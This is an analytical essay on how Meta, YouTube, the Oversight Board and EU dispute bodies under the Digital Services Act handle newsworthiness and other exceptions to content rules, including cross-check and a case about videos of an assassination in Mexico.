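Facebook took a broader approach in September 2019. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, announced that the company would treat politicians' speech as newsworthy as a general rule, with exceptions for advertisements and for posts that put people in danger. Because Facebook presumed that politicians' posts were in the public interest, its staff only had to decide whether the harm was serious enough to outweigh that interest.

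The company withdrew the presumption in June 2021, after the Oversight Board had ruled on its suspension of Trump's accounts. It would now weigh politicians' posts the same way as everyone else's. In *Facebook still has a double standard for politicians*, published by the advocacy group Media Matters, Webb (2021) called this "a minor change to a vague policy" and noted that Facebook would still not fact-check politicians. Meta's yearly counts of allowances leave out refusals, so they don't show whether the change had much effect.

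According to the Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension* (2021), Facebook told the Board that it "has never applied the newsworthiness allowance" to anything on Trump's Facebook page or Instagram account. Facebook corrected this in its formal response a month after the ruling. It had applied the allowance once, to a video of an August 2019 rally in New Hampshire in which Trump mocked a man's weight, breaking the rule against bullying.

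Although the one forgotten video, about a man's weight, was trivial in itself, Facebook gave the wrong answer to a direct question from the Board about perhaps the most closely watched account on the platform. A log of the account, rule and reason for each allowance would have let the company find the answer in seconds. It seems unlikely that Facebook kept better records for less prominent politicians, such as a local councillor in Brazil.

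Posts could also stay up without the allowance. Facebook told the Board that reviewers or automated systems had initially marked 20 other pieces of Trump's content as violations, before the company decided that they were not. Some of these were probably mistakes by the first reviewer. Others may have been exceptions in effect, because staff who want to keep a post can read the rule more generously instead of granting an allowance, which leaves no exception to count. Facebook also told the Board that it had never had "a general rule that is more permissive for content posted by political leaders", which is hard to reconcile with Clegg's announcement.

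### Cross-check: more reviews for some accounts

The 20 posts came up because Trump's accounts were subject to cross-check, a system that gives certain posts further reviews before Meta removes them. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that, according to documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, cross-check covered millions of accounts and had led to billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed. Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice after the Wall Street Journal reported on the documents in September 2021. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, from December 2022, is the most detailed public description of how cross-check worked.

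When a model or a reviewer decided that an ordinary user's post broke a rule, Meta usually removed it. If the account was on a cross-check list, the post stayed fully visible and went through these steps:

1. A regional team with knowledge of the language and the country reviewed it.
2. If that team also found a violation, a more specialized team reviewed it. This team could grant a newsworthiness allowance, or a "spirit of the policy" allowance for a post that breaks the letter of a rule but not its purpose.
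3. In difficult cases, lawyers, communications staff and public policy staff joined the review.
4. In rare cases, the company's senior leadership decided.

Any reviewer who found no violation could end the process and leave the post up, so removal required every reviewer to agree. Extra reviews make removal less likely even if every reviewer is honest and competent. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly clears one violating post in ten, independently of the others. After two reviews, 81% of the violating posts come down. After four, only 66% do. Two identical posts can therefore have quite different chances of staying up because of who posted them, even though nobody has decided that the speaker matters.

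Meta maintained that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading, because only about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified for action reached reviewers who could apply the full set of policies and exceptions. Posts from accounts on the cross-check list were guaranteed to reach those reviewers, so cross-check largely determined who had a realistic chance of a newsworthiness allowance.

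Meta had a dedicated team to make sure that all eligible government officials were on the cross-check list, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. Businesses could qualify through their spending or the revenue they brought in. The most sensitive tag was for accounts where a mistaken removal risked being escalated to the chief executive or chief operating officer. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the content in the list-based reviews. If Meta still enrols officials more thoroughly than journalists, that might help explain why politicians receive so many of the allowances.

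### Delays, mistakes and missing records

The extra reviews took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One review took 222 days. Most people see a post soon after it appears, so a late removal often accomplishes little.

The best-known example is Neymar, the Brazilian footballer, who posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent. There is no public-interest argument for keeping such a post and no difficult question about context. The video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram, according to an internal review reported by the Guardian. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account but had only removed the content. It later announced a deal with Neymar to stream games on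 Facebook. The Board could not establish how many other accounts had escaped the usual penalty, because Meta had no usable data comparing penalties for listed and unlisted accounts.

Meta had a serious defense of cross-check as a whole, which its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) describes as a way to avoid removing posts by mistake. When the Board made its inquiry, Meta was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. Some such mistakes silence a reporter in a war zone or remove a photograph about breast cancer. In different periods of the preceding year, Meta found in extra reviews of posts from listed accounts that between 30% and 90% didn't break the rules, so removing those posts immediately would have been a mistake.

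In 2021 Meta added a second kind of cross-check that also covers ordinary users. An algorithm selects posts from any account, partly by how likely the original moderation decision is to be wrong. Human reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they looked at, but they gave priority to the listed accounts. When nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision anyway. It presumably removed many acceptable posts that the algorithm had flagged as likely mistakes.

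These reversal rates also don't show that the final decisions were right. To find out, Meta would have to give a sample of finished cases to reviewers who didn't know who wrote the posts. The Board found no evidence that the company tracked the accuracy of cross-check decisions, so nobody could tell whether a reversal corrected a mistake or did the user a favor.

The opinion also revealed that Meta uses "technical corrections", which automatically block enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account and are left out of the yearly count of newsworthiness allowances. Meta was applying about a thousand of these corrections a day, far more than the number of newsworthiness allowances it documents in a year. Meta said they mainly concerned spam and impersonation, where a large business might easily trigger the rules by accident. That sounds reasonable for many of them, but Meta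 also admitted that different teams had added corrections to the same accounts without coordination, unintentionally exempting some accounts from a wide variety of rules.

Cross-check decisions were also hard to contest. Meta told neither the users on the list nor the people who reported their posts that a special process applied. In May and June 2022, an average of 35% of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Oversight Board. The program was hard to audit as well. Meta refused to give the Board the list of accounts, citing its users' privacy. Almost five months after the first request, it supplied some basic data about each entry, without names. The Board thought Meta could have disclosed more while still protecting privacy. A single employee could add an account to a list without anyone else having to review it.

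The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide severe violations while reviews continued, separate human rights cases from business partners, and publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners. Meta promised changes that would make cross-check "more effective, accountable and equitable". Meta says it renamed the list-based part of cross-check Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

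### YouTube's exception for context

YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos, in principle regardless of who uploads them. A student and a television network can both show extremist propaganda in a documentary about extremism, but neither may upload it simply to promote the cause.

YouTube's reviewers judge context from the title, the description, and the video's images and audio. The company advises uploaders to explain who appears, what is happening, where and when, or to include criticism or opposing views. For some rules, the explanation has to be in the images or audio, because the description is lost when someone copies the video. This precaution is sensible and gives uploaders something they can act on, but it favors people who edit and narrate their material. A man who films the aftermath of an air strike on his phone, without commentary,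 may produce better evidence than a documentary.

This became a serious problem in 2017, after YouTube had begun to rely more heavily on machine learning to find extremist videos. That August, the New York Times reported that the company had removed thousands of videos that could help document atrocities in Syria. Some belonged to activists and monitoring groups that had spent years collecting evidence of war crimes. YouTube replied that with so many videos it sometimes made the wrong call, and that it restored videos when alerted to a mistake. It did restore many of them. However, that remedy depends on the uploader being alive, having access to the account and noticing the removal, which can't be assumed in a war zone.

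The 2017 systems were much cruder than today's models, so their error rate is weak evidence of how an AI moderator would perform now. Missing information is a more lasting problem, because the same clip can be propaganda on one channel and evidence on another, and a moderator that sees only the clip can't tell which it is. To help with the next video from the same channel, a precedent would have to record the uploader's purpose and not just the footage, for example "kept, because this channel archives evidence".

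### Training examples as unpublished precedents

In June 2025, the New York Times reported that YouTube had changed its instructions to reviewers in December 2024. Reviewers had been allowed to keep a video up in the public interest if no more than a quarter of it broke the rules, and the change raised that limit to half. Public interest covered subjects such as elections, race, gender, abortion and immigration. YouTube responded that it updates its guidance because the meaning of public interest keeps evolving. It also argued that such exceptions apply to a small fraction of videos and can keep an hours-long news podcast from being removed over one short violent clip.

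The podcast is a good example, but it doesn't explain why the limit had to double, because one short clip in a program of several hours was already far below a quarter. The change matters for an hour-long video with 20 minutes of violations, which would have exceeded the old limit but falls within the new one. The same video could fail moderation in November 2024 and pass in January 2025, with no announcement of the change.

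A limit on the share of a video that may break the rules is easy to apply consistently, and software could measure that share better than people can. But the share is a poor measure of harm. If a half-hour video contains 20 minutes of rule-breaking material, adding ten minutes of harmless chat would cut the share from two-thirds to half and bring the video within the limit. A single sentence containing somebody's home address can also do more damage than half an hour of insults.

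The instructions came with worked examples. In one, reviewers were to leave up a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes, because the public interest outweighed the risk of harm. In another, a commentator in a South Korean video imagined the country's former president being executed by guillotine. According to the training material, this wish wasn't feasible.

Examples like these act as precedents. Each has facts, an outcome and a reason, and a reviewer who thinks the vaccine video should come down is still expected to leave up the next one like it. The examples probably make 1,000 reviewers more consistent than a phrase like "public interest" would on its own. As with other precedents, reviewers have to decide how far each one extends. If the guillotine is allowed because nobody is likely to build one, almost any death wish that is elaborate enough would be allowed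 for the same reason, while a wish to see the same man shot might still break the rules.

Outsiders knew about these examples only because a newspaper had seen them. An uploader who appeals can describe the context of a video, but can't argue that it resembles the vaccine example or differs from the guillotine one. Uploaders would have the same problem if the examples were used to train or instruct an AI moderator, even if the model followed them perfectly. YouTube has some reason to keep the exact limit secret, since people can pad their videos to stay under it. That reason applies much less to the worked examples, which YouTube could publish with the reasoning but without the uploaders' names.

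## Appeals with and without precedent: the Oversight Board and the EU's dispute bodies

The Oversight Board publishes its decisions with reasons, whereas YouTube's reviewers work from examples that uploaders never see. The Board's charter also gives its decisions weight in later cases. Users in the European Union can also appeal to newer dispute bodies created under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on how online services handle content. These bodies rule on far more cases than the Board but have no system of precedent. Comparing them with the Board helps show what precedent adds to an appeal beyond the benefits of independent review.

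### How the Board takes and decides a case

The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) defines the Board's powers, and the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) set out its procedure. Someone who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then has 15 days to appeal to the Board. Both the person who posted and a person who reported the post can appeal, so the Board can review decisions to leave posts up as well as decisions to remove them. Meta can also refer cases to the Board.

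A committee of Board members chooses the cases by majority vote. It looks for cases that could guide many later decisions, and the bylaws give "precedential impact" as an example criterion. Most people who appeal therefore get no ruling, even if Meta treated them badly. For a standard case, the staff assign five members at random, including at least one from the region concerned. The panel receives a statement from the user, along with Meta's case history and justification, and can consult outside experts. If the members can't agree, the majority decides. All the Board's members (20 in July 2026; Oversight Board, 2026) see the draft before it is published, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel. The published decision includes the dissenting views.

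Selecting a case for the Oversight Board can take 90 days, and the Board aims to decide within 90 days of announcing it. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerns a fake video from November 2025 in which a Scottish councillor seems to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. The councillor and another user reported it, but Meta's systems gave the post a low priority and no human reviewed it. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed it. The other user then appealed to the Board. Meta reviewed the video only after the Board raised the case, and concluded that it broke no rule.

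In September 2026, ten months after the video appeared, the Board ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech. The majority read the video as accusing refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought that it was aimed at the politician's supposed opinions and that political speech deserves more protection.

Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The Board often adds recommendations about Meta's rules or how it enforces them. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days, but it may reject them.

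### How much an earlier decision weighs

Under the Oversight Board's charter, earlier decisions have "precedential value", and the Board should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are "substantially similar". This is weaker than precedent in the strict sense, because a panel can still decide the other way if it finds the earlier decision unconvincing.

The charter also leaves "substantially similar" undefined, whereas the *a fortiori* test specifies exactly when a new case is at least as strong as an old one. The clause joins facts, policies and other factors with an "or", so a decision about a very different post might count as a precedent just because the same rule applies. The charter has no procedure for distinguishing or overruling a decision. A panel that departs from an earlier decision doesn't have to explain why, although the other members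 will probably notice the conflict when they read the draft.

Even so, unlike Meta's newsworthiness page and YouTube's training material, the clause lets users argue from earlier decisions. The bylaws list the Board's previous decisions among the resources that people may use when they write an appeal. A human rights group whose video of prisoners of war is removed could cite the Armenian decision and argue that its own video has at least as good a claim. If the panel disagrees, the group can read why.

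Meta writes the rules, so it can deprive a precedent of force by changing the rule behind it. A legislature can also override a court by passing a new statute, but it is rarely a party to the case it overrides, whereas Meta is always a party.

Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, argue that critics are wrong to measure the Board against domestic courts because it is more like an international human rights tribunal. Such a tribunal typically decides whether one state violated one person's rights, then depends on governments to apply its reasoning more widely. The comparison is fair, and it means that what Meta does after a ruling matters more than the charter's precedent clause, because the clause covers the Board's panels and not Meta's reviewers or models.

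### Copies of the same post

Meta's one duty beyond the disputed post is to look for "identical content with parallel context" on its platforms and treat it the same way, if Meta determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. After the ruling on the fake councillor, for example, Meta should look for and remove other copies of the video, but presumably not a copy that a journalist posted to expose the fake.

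This is a very narrow precedent. Schauer pointed out in his 1987 article that if a precedent covered only identical facts, nothing would be a precedent for anything else. A fake video of a different councillor with the same script would fall outside the duty. For cases that are merely similar, the bylaws provide only that the Board's decisions will inform how Meta refines its policies.

The duty also applies to content that "remains" on Meta's platforms. Read literally, it doesn't cover copies that Meta has already removed, so if the Board rules that Meta should have left a post up, Meta may restore the removed copies but doesn't have to. A ruling against an exception therefore extends to copies more easily than a ruling in favor of one.

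Meta also has wide discretion to decide that a ruling doesn't extend to a particular copy. Software can find the same file quickly, but a person or an AI system has to read the caption to judge whether the context is parallel. The bylaws don't require Meta to report how many copies it found or why it left some of them alone, so outsiders can't check these decisions. Meta can amend this part of the bylaws after consulting the Board if the trustees who help manage the Board's operations consent. It needs the votes of two-thirds of the Board's members only if the change would take away a power the Board already has.

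### A video from a Haitian police station

In May 2023, when vigilantes in Haiti were killing suspected gang members, a Facebook user posted a video of a crowd entering a police station, trying to break into a cell holding a man, and shouting threats at him. One of Meta's Trusted Partners, outside organizations that alert the company to dangerous posts, reported the video. Meta removed it nearly three weeks after it appeared, and didn't grant a newsworthiness allowance.

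In December 2023, the Board agreed that the video broke the rule against incitement, but a majority thought the video should have received an allowance by the time Meta acted. It showed the public something important about the breakdown of order in Haiti, and after almost three weeks it was less likely to set off more violence. The minority thought the danger was still too great because the vigilante attacks had not stopped.

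The majority's reasoning is sensible for this one video, because a removal that comes too late to prevent much harm still deprives the public of the information. It is awkward as a general rule, though, because Meta's slowness helped turn a post it should have removed into one it should have kept. If two people uploaded the same video on the same day, and Meta reached one copy on the second day and the other on the twentieth, they could get different outcomes, and both would be correct under this reasoning.

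The decision is also easy to misuse as a precedent. Under the *a fortiori* test, the post can stay up partly because the danger has faded. A similar video from this morning lacks that reason, so the decision doesn't protect it, even if everything visible in it is the same. An AI moderator that found only "crowd attacks prisoner, kept as newsworthy" in a store of past decisions might leave up a call to violence while the crowd was still gathering. The record would need to include how old the post was when Meta made its decision and why that mattered.

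The Board also recommended that Meta look into how quickly it responds to Trusted Partners. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), Meta resolved 69% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% in the second quarter of 2024, although it received four times as much content from them. The first figure dates from a year and a half before the decision, so Meta may have made part of this improvement before the Board asked.

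### The Board's caseload

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of the decisions were summary decisions, which have no precedential value. The Board issues them when Meta reverses its decision on a post after the Board has selected the case. That leaves 32 standard and two expedited decisions, so the Board added at most 34 precedents in 2024 for all of Meta's content rules worldwide.

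Recommendations can reach much further than precedents. The Board had made 317 of them since 2021, and it reports that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already follows 74% of them. This figure makes both the Board and Meta look better because it includes unfinished and unproven work. By August 2025, published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47. Meta had reported progress on another 89 and said it had completed a further 47, but without publishing evidence of completion. It had declined 46 and left out or reframed 26.

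Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a higher figure, stating that the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of" 81% of 309 recommendations. A promise to explore feasibility doesn't commit Meta to much. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

A few recommendations have clearly mattered, including one about exceptions. A 2022 case concerned a video of a sexual assault on a woman in India, which a user had posted to raise awareness. The Board recommended an exception to the rule on sexual exploitation for such posts, if they contain no nudity and meet certain other criteria, and Meta adopted it. Over three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that raised awareness of harassment or abuse in line with the new criteria,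 some of which it would previously have removed. By comparison, it granted 44 newsworthiness allowances in the year to June 2025. The decision had this effect because Meta turned the Board's reasoning into a written clause, which reviewers could apply without reading the case.

### Political accounts before two elections

In autumn 2026, Meta made several mistakes with political accounts. In the United States, it removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, shortly before the midterm elections. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression.

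In Brazil, Meta stopped President Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements. It told the campaign that "some of its activities don't follow our rules", without saying which activities or which rules (Martins, 2026, *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*). On the same day, Meta took down an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video about alleged scandals involving Lula's opponent. It later reversed both decisions, in Lula's case after his party appealed.

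The Board's co-chairs responded on October 20, five days before Brazil's runoff, with a statement, which, unlike a ruling, is not binding. The Oversight Board (2026) called for "transparent and consistent" enforcement during elections and complained of recurring failures. It said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and that Meta should have escalated the Lula case to expert reviewers. It also asked why the No Kings accounts weren't in cross-check, the program of extra reviews for listed accounts.

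The Board's request would not quite produce consistency in the sense of treating like cases alike. A place in cross-check would have protected No Kings, but it would not have helped a local activist with 400 followers if Meta had removed their account by the same mistake. The Board still has a decent reason for asking, because time lost in the last weeks of an election campaign can't be recovered, and a mistake about a large political account affects many more people.

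The co-chairs also asked for measurements. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had called on Meta to build a framework for evaluating its election work and to share the resulting figures. Four years later, Meta publishes counts of removed accounts and stored advertisements, among other things, but still does not publish how often it gets political content wrong. Without that figure, the public cannot tell how common mistakes like the No Kings removal are.

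The statement supports its warning about removing political speech with three earlier cases, all about posts: one on elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, one on a protest slogan in Iran and one on a satirical picture of the Democratic candidates in the 2024 US election. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, users can appeal about posts, but appeals about profiles, pages and advertisements are only a future possibility. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reported that the Board published its first ruling on account bans in June 2026 and asked for a fair appeals process and more consistency. But it seems neither No Kings nor the Lula campaign could have obtained a binding decision through the ordinary process.

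### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Meta would probably have broken EU law if it had sent the Lula campaign's notice to a politician in Spain. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or the clause of the platform's rules that the user broke, whether the platform used automated tools to find or assess the content, and how to appeal.

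Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. An AI moderator may therefore make the first decision alone and help with the complaint, but a person has to be involved before the platform rejects it. The DSA doesn't specify how long that person must spend or how often they should disagree with the model, so a platform could technically comply by having an employee approve whatever the model suggests. The two people who reported the fake councillor might still have done better under this rule than they did in Scotland, where the DSA doesn't apply and no human read their appeals.

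Under Article 21 of the DSA, a user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding solution. The DSA also gives the body's decisions no weight in later disputes. The closest provision to precedent lets a platform refuse to engage if a dispute about the same information and grounds has already been resolved. This prevents repeat claims but gives no guidance about similar posts. Users can choose between certified bodies, so two people with nearly identical posts may get different answers, and there is no higher body to settle the difference.

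Online platforms, except small ones, must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, which holds billions of entries. Researchers can count how often a platform removes posts under a particular kind of rule, or how often it decides automatically. But the database doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a platform treated two similar posts alike.

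It also leaves out most exceptions, although it covers nearly every removal. Article 17 applies only to restrictions, so a platform doesn't have to report leaving a post up without restricting it. The 44 newsworthiness allowances would appear, if at all, only where Meta added something like a warning screen or an age limit. Auditors could see the other exceptions if the law also required a statement whenever a platform finds that a post breaks a rule but decides to keep it.

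### What one dispute body found

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its staff check whether a platform's decision fits the platform's own rules, including any exceptions the platform makes for human rights reasons.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions. It compares with the Oversight Board as follows:

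| | Oversight Board, 2024 | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals or disputes received | 558,235 | over 24,000 |
| Decisions after seeing the content | 65 | 2,907 |
| Decisions without seeing it | none | 7,378 |
| Time | up to 90 days to select, 90-day target to decide | 65 days on average |
| Binds the platform | yes, on that post | no |
| Weight in later cases | "highly persuasive", except summary decisions | none |

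The 7,378 decisions made without content, 72% of the total, are default decisions, which the Centre may issue in the user's favor when a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days. Most of these disputes concern suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150 of them. A default decision contains no finding about whether the platform was right and isn't binding, so the user usually gains very little. The Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

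Where the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed, 63% for posts it had left up, and 35% for account suspensions. These rates are a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong in general, because people mostly dispute decisions that look wrong to them, and platforms choose which content to hand over. Disputes over alleged hate speech that a platform had left up also raised the overall rate. They made up almost half of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of them, compared with about 48% of all other cases.

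Individual decisions can be useful to the people involved. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. But a second photographer with a similar picture would have to start again and could not rely on the first decision as a precedent. The Centre also doesn't know how often platforms carry out its decisions, because they don't consistently report this.

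The Centre plans instead to use statistics to make its decisions matter beyond the single case. Appeals Centre Europe's first report, its *Transparency Report* (2025), describes these statistics as a future "heatmap" of the platforms' most common mistakes. If the Centre keeps overturning 70% of one platform's decisions under one rule, a regulator has a reason to investigate that rule, and nobody has to argue about which cases are alike. But the statistics don't show a reviewer what to do with the next post.

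### Single cases and mass decisions

Even a few thousand rulings a year are few beside the millions of posts that Meta acts on every day. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that more rulings wouldn't solve the problem, because the most important choices come earlier, when a company decides how confident a model must be before it removes a post, how many reviewers to hire for each language, and which reports a human will read. Appeals reach only the users who complain, and correcting their cases leaves those choices unchanged. In her view, people ask for better appeals because they tend to picture content moderation as a long series of small court cases. She would regulate the system instead, for example by separating enforcement staff from staff with commercial interests and by auditing the quality of decisions.

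Suppose a model checks 10,000 videos that document war crimes and 100,000 propaganda videos with similar footage. On a lenient setting, it wrongly removes 200 of the documentary videos and misses 30,000 of the propaganda ones. On a strict setting, it wrongly removes 600 and misses 5,000. A panel that reviews one wrongly removed documentary video will order the platform to restore it under either setting, so its ruling doesn't help anyone choose between them.

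In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek also argues that the Board has avoided the hardest and most controversial questions and hasn't offered a meaningful way to measure its impact. The second criticism is less true now that the Board publishes figures such as response times for Trusted Partners, but most of these figures come from Meta, and the periods compared don't always isolate the Board's effect. For example, the Board reports that widely viewed posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", rose by 19.5% after Meta relaxed its rule on the word. It compared different months before and after the change, so news events may explain part of the rise.

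The best reply to Douek is that a single case can expose a fault that averages hide. A system can be 99% accurate overall and still fail completely for one group of users or one kind of post. Meta's totals would not have revealed that the allowance for the Sudanese video was mishandled, or that a councillor's report and appeal could both be closed without a human reading them. The Board found these faults because it examined individual posts and asked Meta what had happened to each one at every step. It similarly found a problem with a matching bank when it ruled on a Colombian cartoon.

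The Board's cases can't show how common such a fault is, though, because the Board chooses them for their importance rather than at random. Even a dramatic failure may be rare. To measure how common it is, Meta or a regulator would have to draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 appeals and count how many a human read. Douek's audits would supply that count, but the auditors would have to know what to look for, and cases are a good way to learn that.

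Other critics accept the Board's case-by-case method but want its precedents to have more effect. Scholars who assessed the Board in 2022 proposed that the Board, not Meta, should decide when a past ruling applies. They also wanted clearer definitions of "identical content", "parallel context" and feasibility, and suggested applying rulings to decisions under appeal instead of searching all content still online. This last change would do the most for exceptions, because a user whose post Meta had removed could then benefit from a ruling that a similar post should stay up, which the present duty doesn't guarantee.

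Their most ambitious proposal is to add panels of ordinary users below the Board. Each panel would consist of Meta users from the relevant region, picked at random and paid a little, who would decide only whether an earlier ruling covers the new case. If none did, Meta's decision would stand unless the Board took the case. The Board could also correct a panel that misread a precedent.

If five users spent ten minutes on each of the 558,235 appeals from 2024, the work would take about 465,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 260 people. Meta already employs many times that number of reviewers, so the workload seems manageable. It is much less certain that the panels would agree with each other. A panel in Bogotá and one in Nairobi could read the same ruling on a war video and disagree about whether it protects all evidence of war crimes or only footage in which the victims are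 already known to be alive. The Board would have to settle that in advance in its reasoning, in language that people new to the case could apply in ten minutes.

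## Four videos of one assassination, and banks that copy decisions

On May 29, 2024, a gunman killed José Alfredo Cabrera Barrientos, a candidate for mayor in the Mexican state of Guerrero, at a rally on the last day of campaigning. The next day, four accounts posted similar videos of the shooting on Facebook and Instagram. Meta kept two of the posts under its newsworthiness allowance and removed the other two. The Oversight Board reviewed all four in one ruling, *Candidate for Mayor Assassinated in Mexico* (2024). The case is a good test of consistency because the footage hardly differs, so only the accounts, the captions and one link can explain the different outcomes.

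### The rule and the matching bank

Soon after this killing, Meta designated it as one of its "violating violent events". For such events, Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* policy bans footage by the perpetrators and "third-party imagery depicting the moment of such attacks on visible victims", which includes video by bystanders and journalists. The policy lets users report on dangerous groups and condemn them, but under Meta's internal guidelines, reviewers must remove the footage "regardless of sharing context".

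Meta told the Board it was so strict because the footage can inspire copycats and serve as propaganda for the attackers, and because the victims and their families never agreed to the attention. Both harms can occur whatever the caption says, since a would-be attacker can learn from a news report and a widow can come across the video on a newspaper's page.

A rule that ignores the caption is also easy to automate. Meta's experts had already decided that another version of the video broke the rule, and had added it to a matching bank. Software converts each image or video in the bank into a hash, a string of data that represents the file, and uses it to find matches on the platform. Meta can set a bank to delete matches, cover them with a warning screen, or leave them alone. It set this one to delete matches without giving users a strike, a penalty that can lead to account restrictions, because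 some might be sharing the footage to condemn the attack.

The bank matched all four posts. Two then went to Meta's experts for another review, and Meta removed the other two automatically. The Board didn't establish why the posts were treated differently, but it pointed to cross-check as a system that can escalate posts this way.

| | First post | Second post | Third post | Fourth post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
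| News source | large media organization | large media organization | user resharing another media organization's post | media organization |
| Caption | 23 candidates murdered this election cycle | governor condemns the killing | facts of the killing; resharer added nothing | casualties, governor's statement, footage has gone viral |
| User's own warning | none mentioned | yes | none mentioned | none mentioned |
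| Link to an uncensored copy | no | no | yes, on Telegram | no |
| Views | about 59,000 | over 1 million | about 17,000 | about 11,000 |
| Meta's outcome | kept, with warning screen and label | kept, with warning screen and label | removed | removed |
| The Board's view | keep | keep | remove (majority) | restore, with warning screen |

### Why the fourth post should have stayed up

Meta kept the first two posts because the outlets had "wide national reach", the captions linked the killing to election violence, and the posts reported the official response. It also mentioned that the first post left out the exact moment of the shooting and that the second carried its own warning. Each post apparently lacked the other's precaution, so Meta can't have required either one.

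The fourth post also came from a media organization, and its caption also reported the facts and the governor's statement. But the strict *a fortiori* test still doesn't require Meta to keep it. The post lacks one reason for keeping it, the outlet's wide reach, and Meta found a new reason for removing it, the remark that the footage had gone viral. Meta was therefore free to distinguish it from the first two posts if at least one of these differences matters.

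Reach is a poor reason to keep a post. A large audience increases the harms that Meta was worried about, and the second post showed the killing to about 90 times as many people as the fourth. An outlet's size could help staff who had to decide without reading the post, because large outlets may have more careful editors, but the experts who reviewed the fourth post could read its caption. The Board didn't discuss reach separately and found no material difference between the posts.

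Meta's other reason was that the remark about going viral sensationalized the footage. This has some merit, because such a remark advertises the video and may suggest to other gangs that a public killing gets attention. The Board replied that the remark showed how much the event mattered to the public, and that it appeared alongside the casualties and other facts. The Board's argument is stronger, because the remark added nothing to the footage and the second post's view count of over a million advertises a killing at least as well. The Board also found no evidence that the killers had filmed the video or that anyone had used it to inspire copycats.

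The Board also stressed how dangerous Mexico is for journalists, but this argument is weaker because the Board's case listing gives the fourth post's location as Argentina. The danger may still be a reason to protect foreign coverage, since local reporters sometimes censor themselves, but the Board didn't argue this.

The timing partly excuses Meta's original removal, since all four posts went up on the same day and a decision can hardly serve as a precedent for another made within hours of it. It doesn't excuse Meta's later refusal. When the Board took up the fourth post, Meta's experts reviewed it again, with their own decisions on the first two available for comparison, and still refused the allowance.

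### The link in the third post

The third post is harder because a message on the video, repeated in the caption, said an "uncensored" version was available on Telegram. Under the *a fortiori* test, the link is a new reason against the post, so the first two decisions do not determine the outcome.

A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the post should come down. They thought the link was a way around Meta's ban, and that the user had added no comment suggesting an intention to inform people or condemn the killing. The Board checked the Telegram channel and found graphic footage of this assassination and of beheadings. A minority thought the post was similar enough to the others to deserve the allowance, and argued that a hyperlink by itself does not publish the material it leads to.

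The user's silence is weak support for the majority's conclusion, because Meta extended its allowance to anyone who reshared the first two posts, apparently without requiring them to add a comment. The reshared caption in the third post also gave facts about the killing. The majority's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the link. The minority is right that linking to a video differs from publishing it, but a link can still make a post more harmful by sending viewers to footage that Meta would delete.

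This part of the ruling is unclear as a precedent. A later panel could read it to mean that a link to uncensored footage is enough to lose the allowance, or that a link matters only when the user says nothing else. An investigative report that links to the same channel as evidence would keep the allowance only under the second reading.

### Finding the posts that qualify

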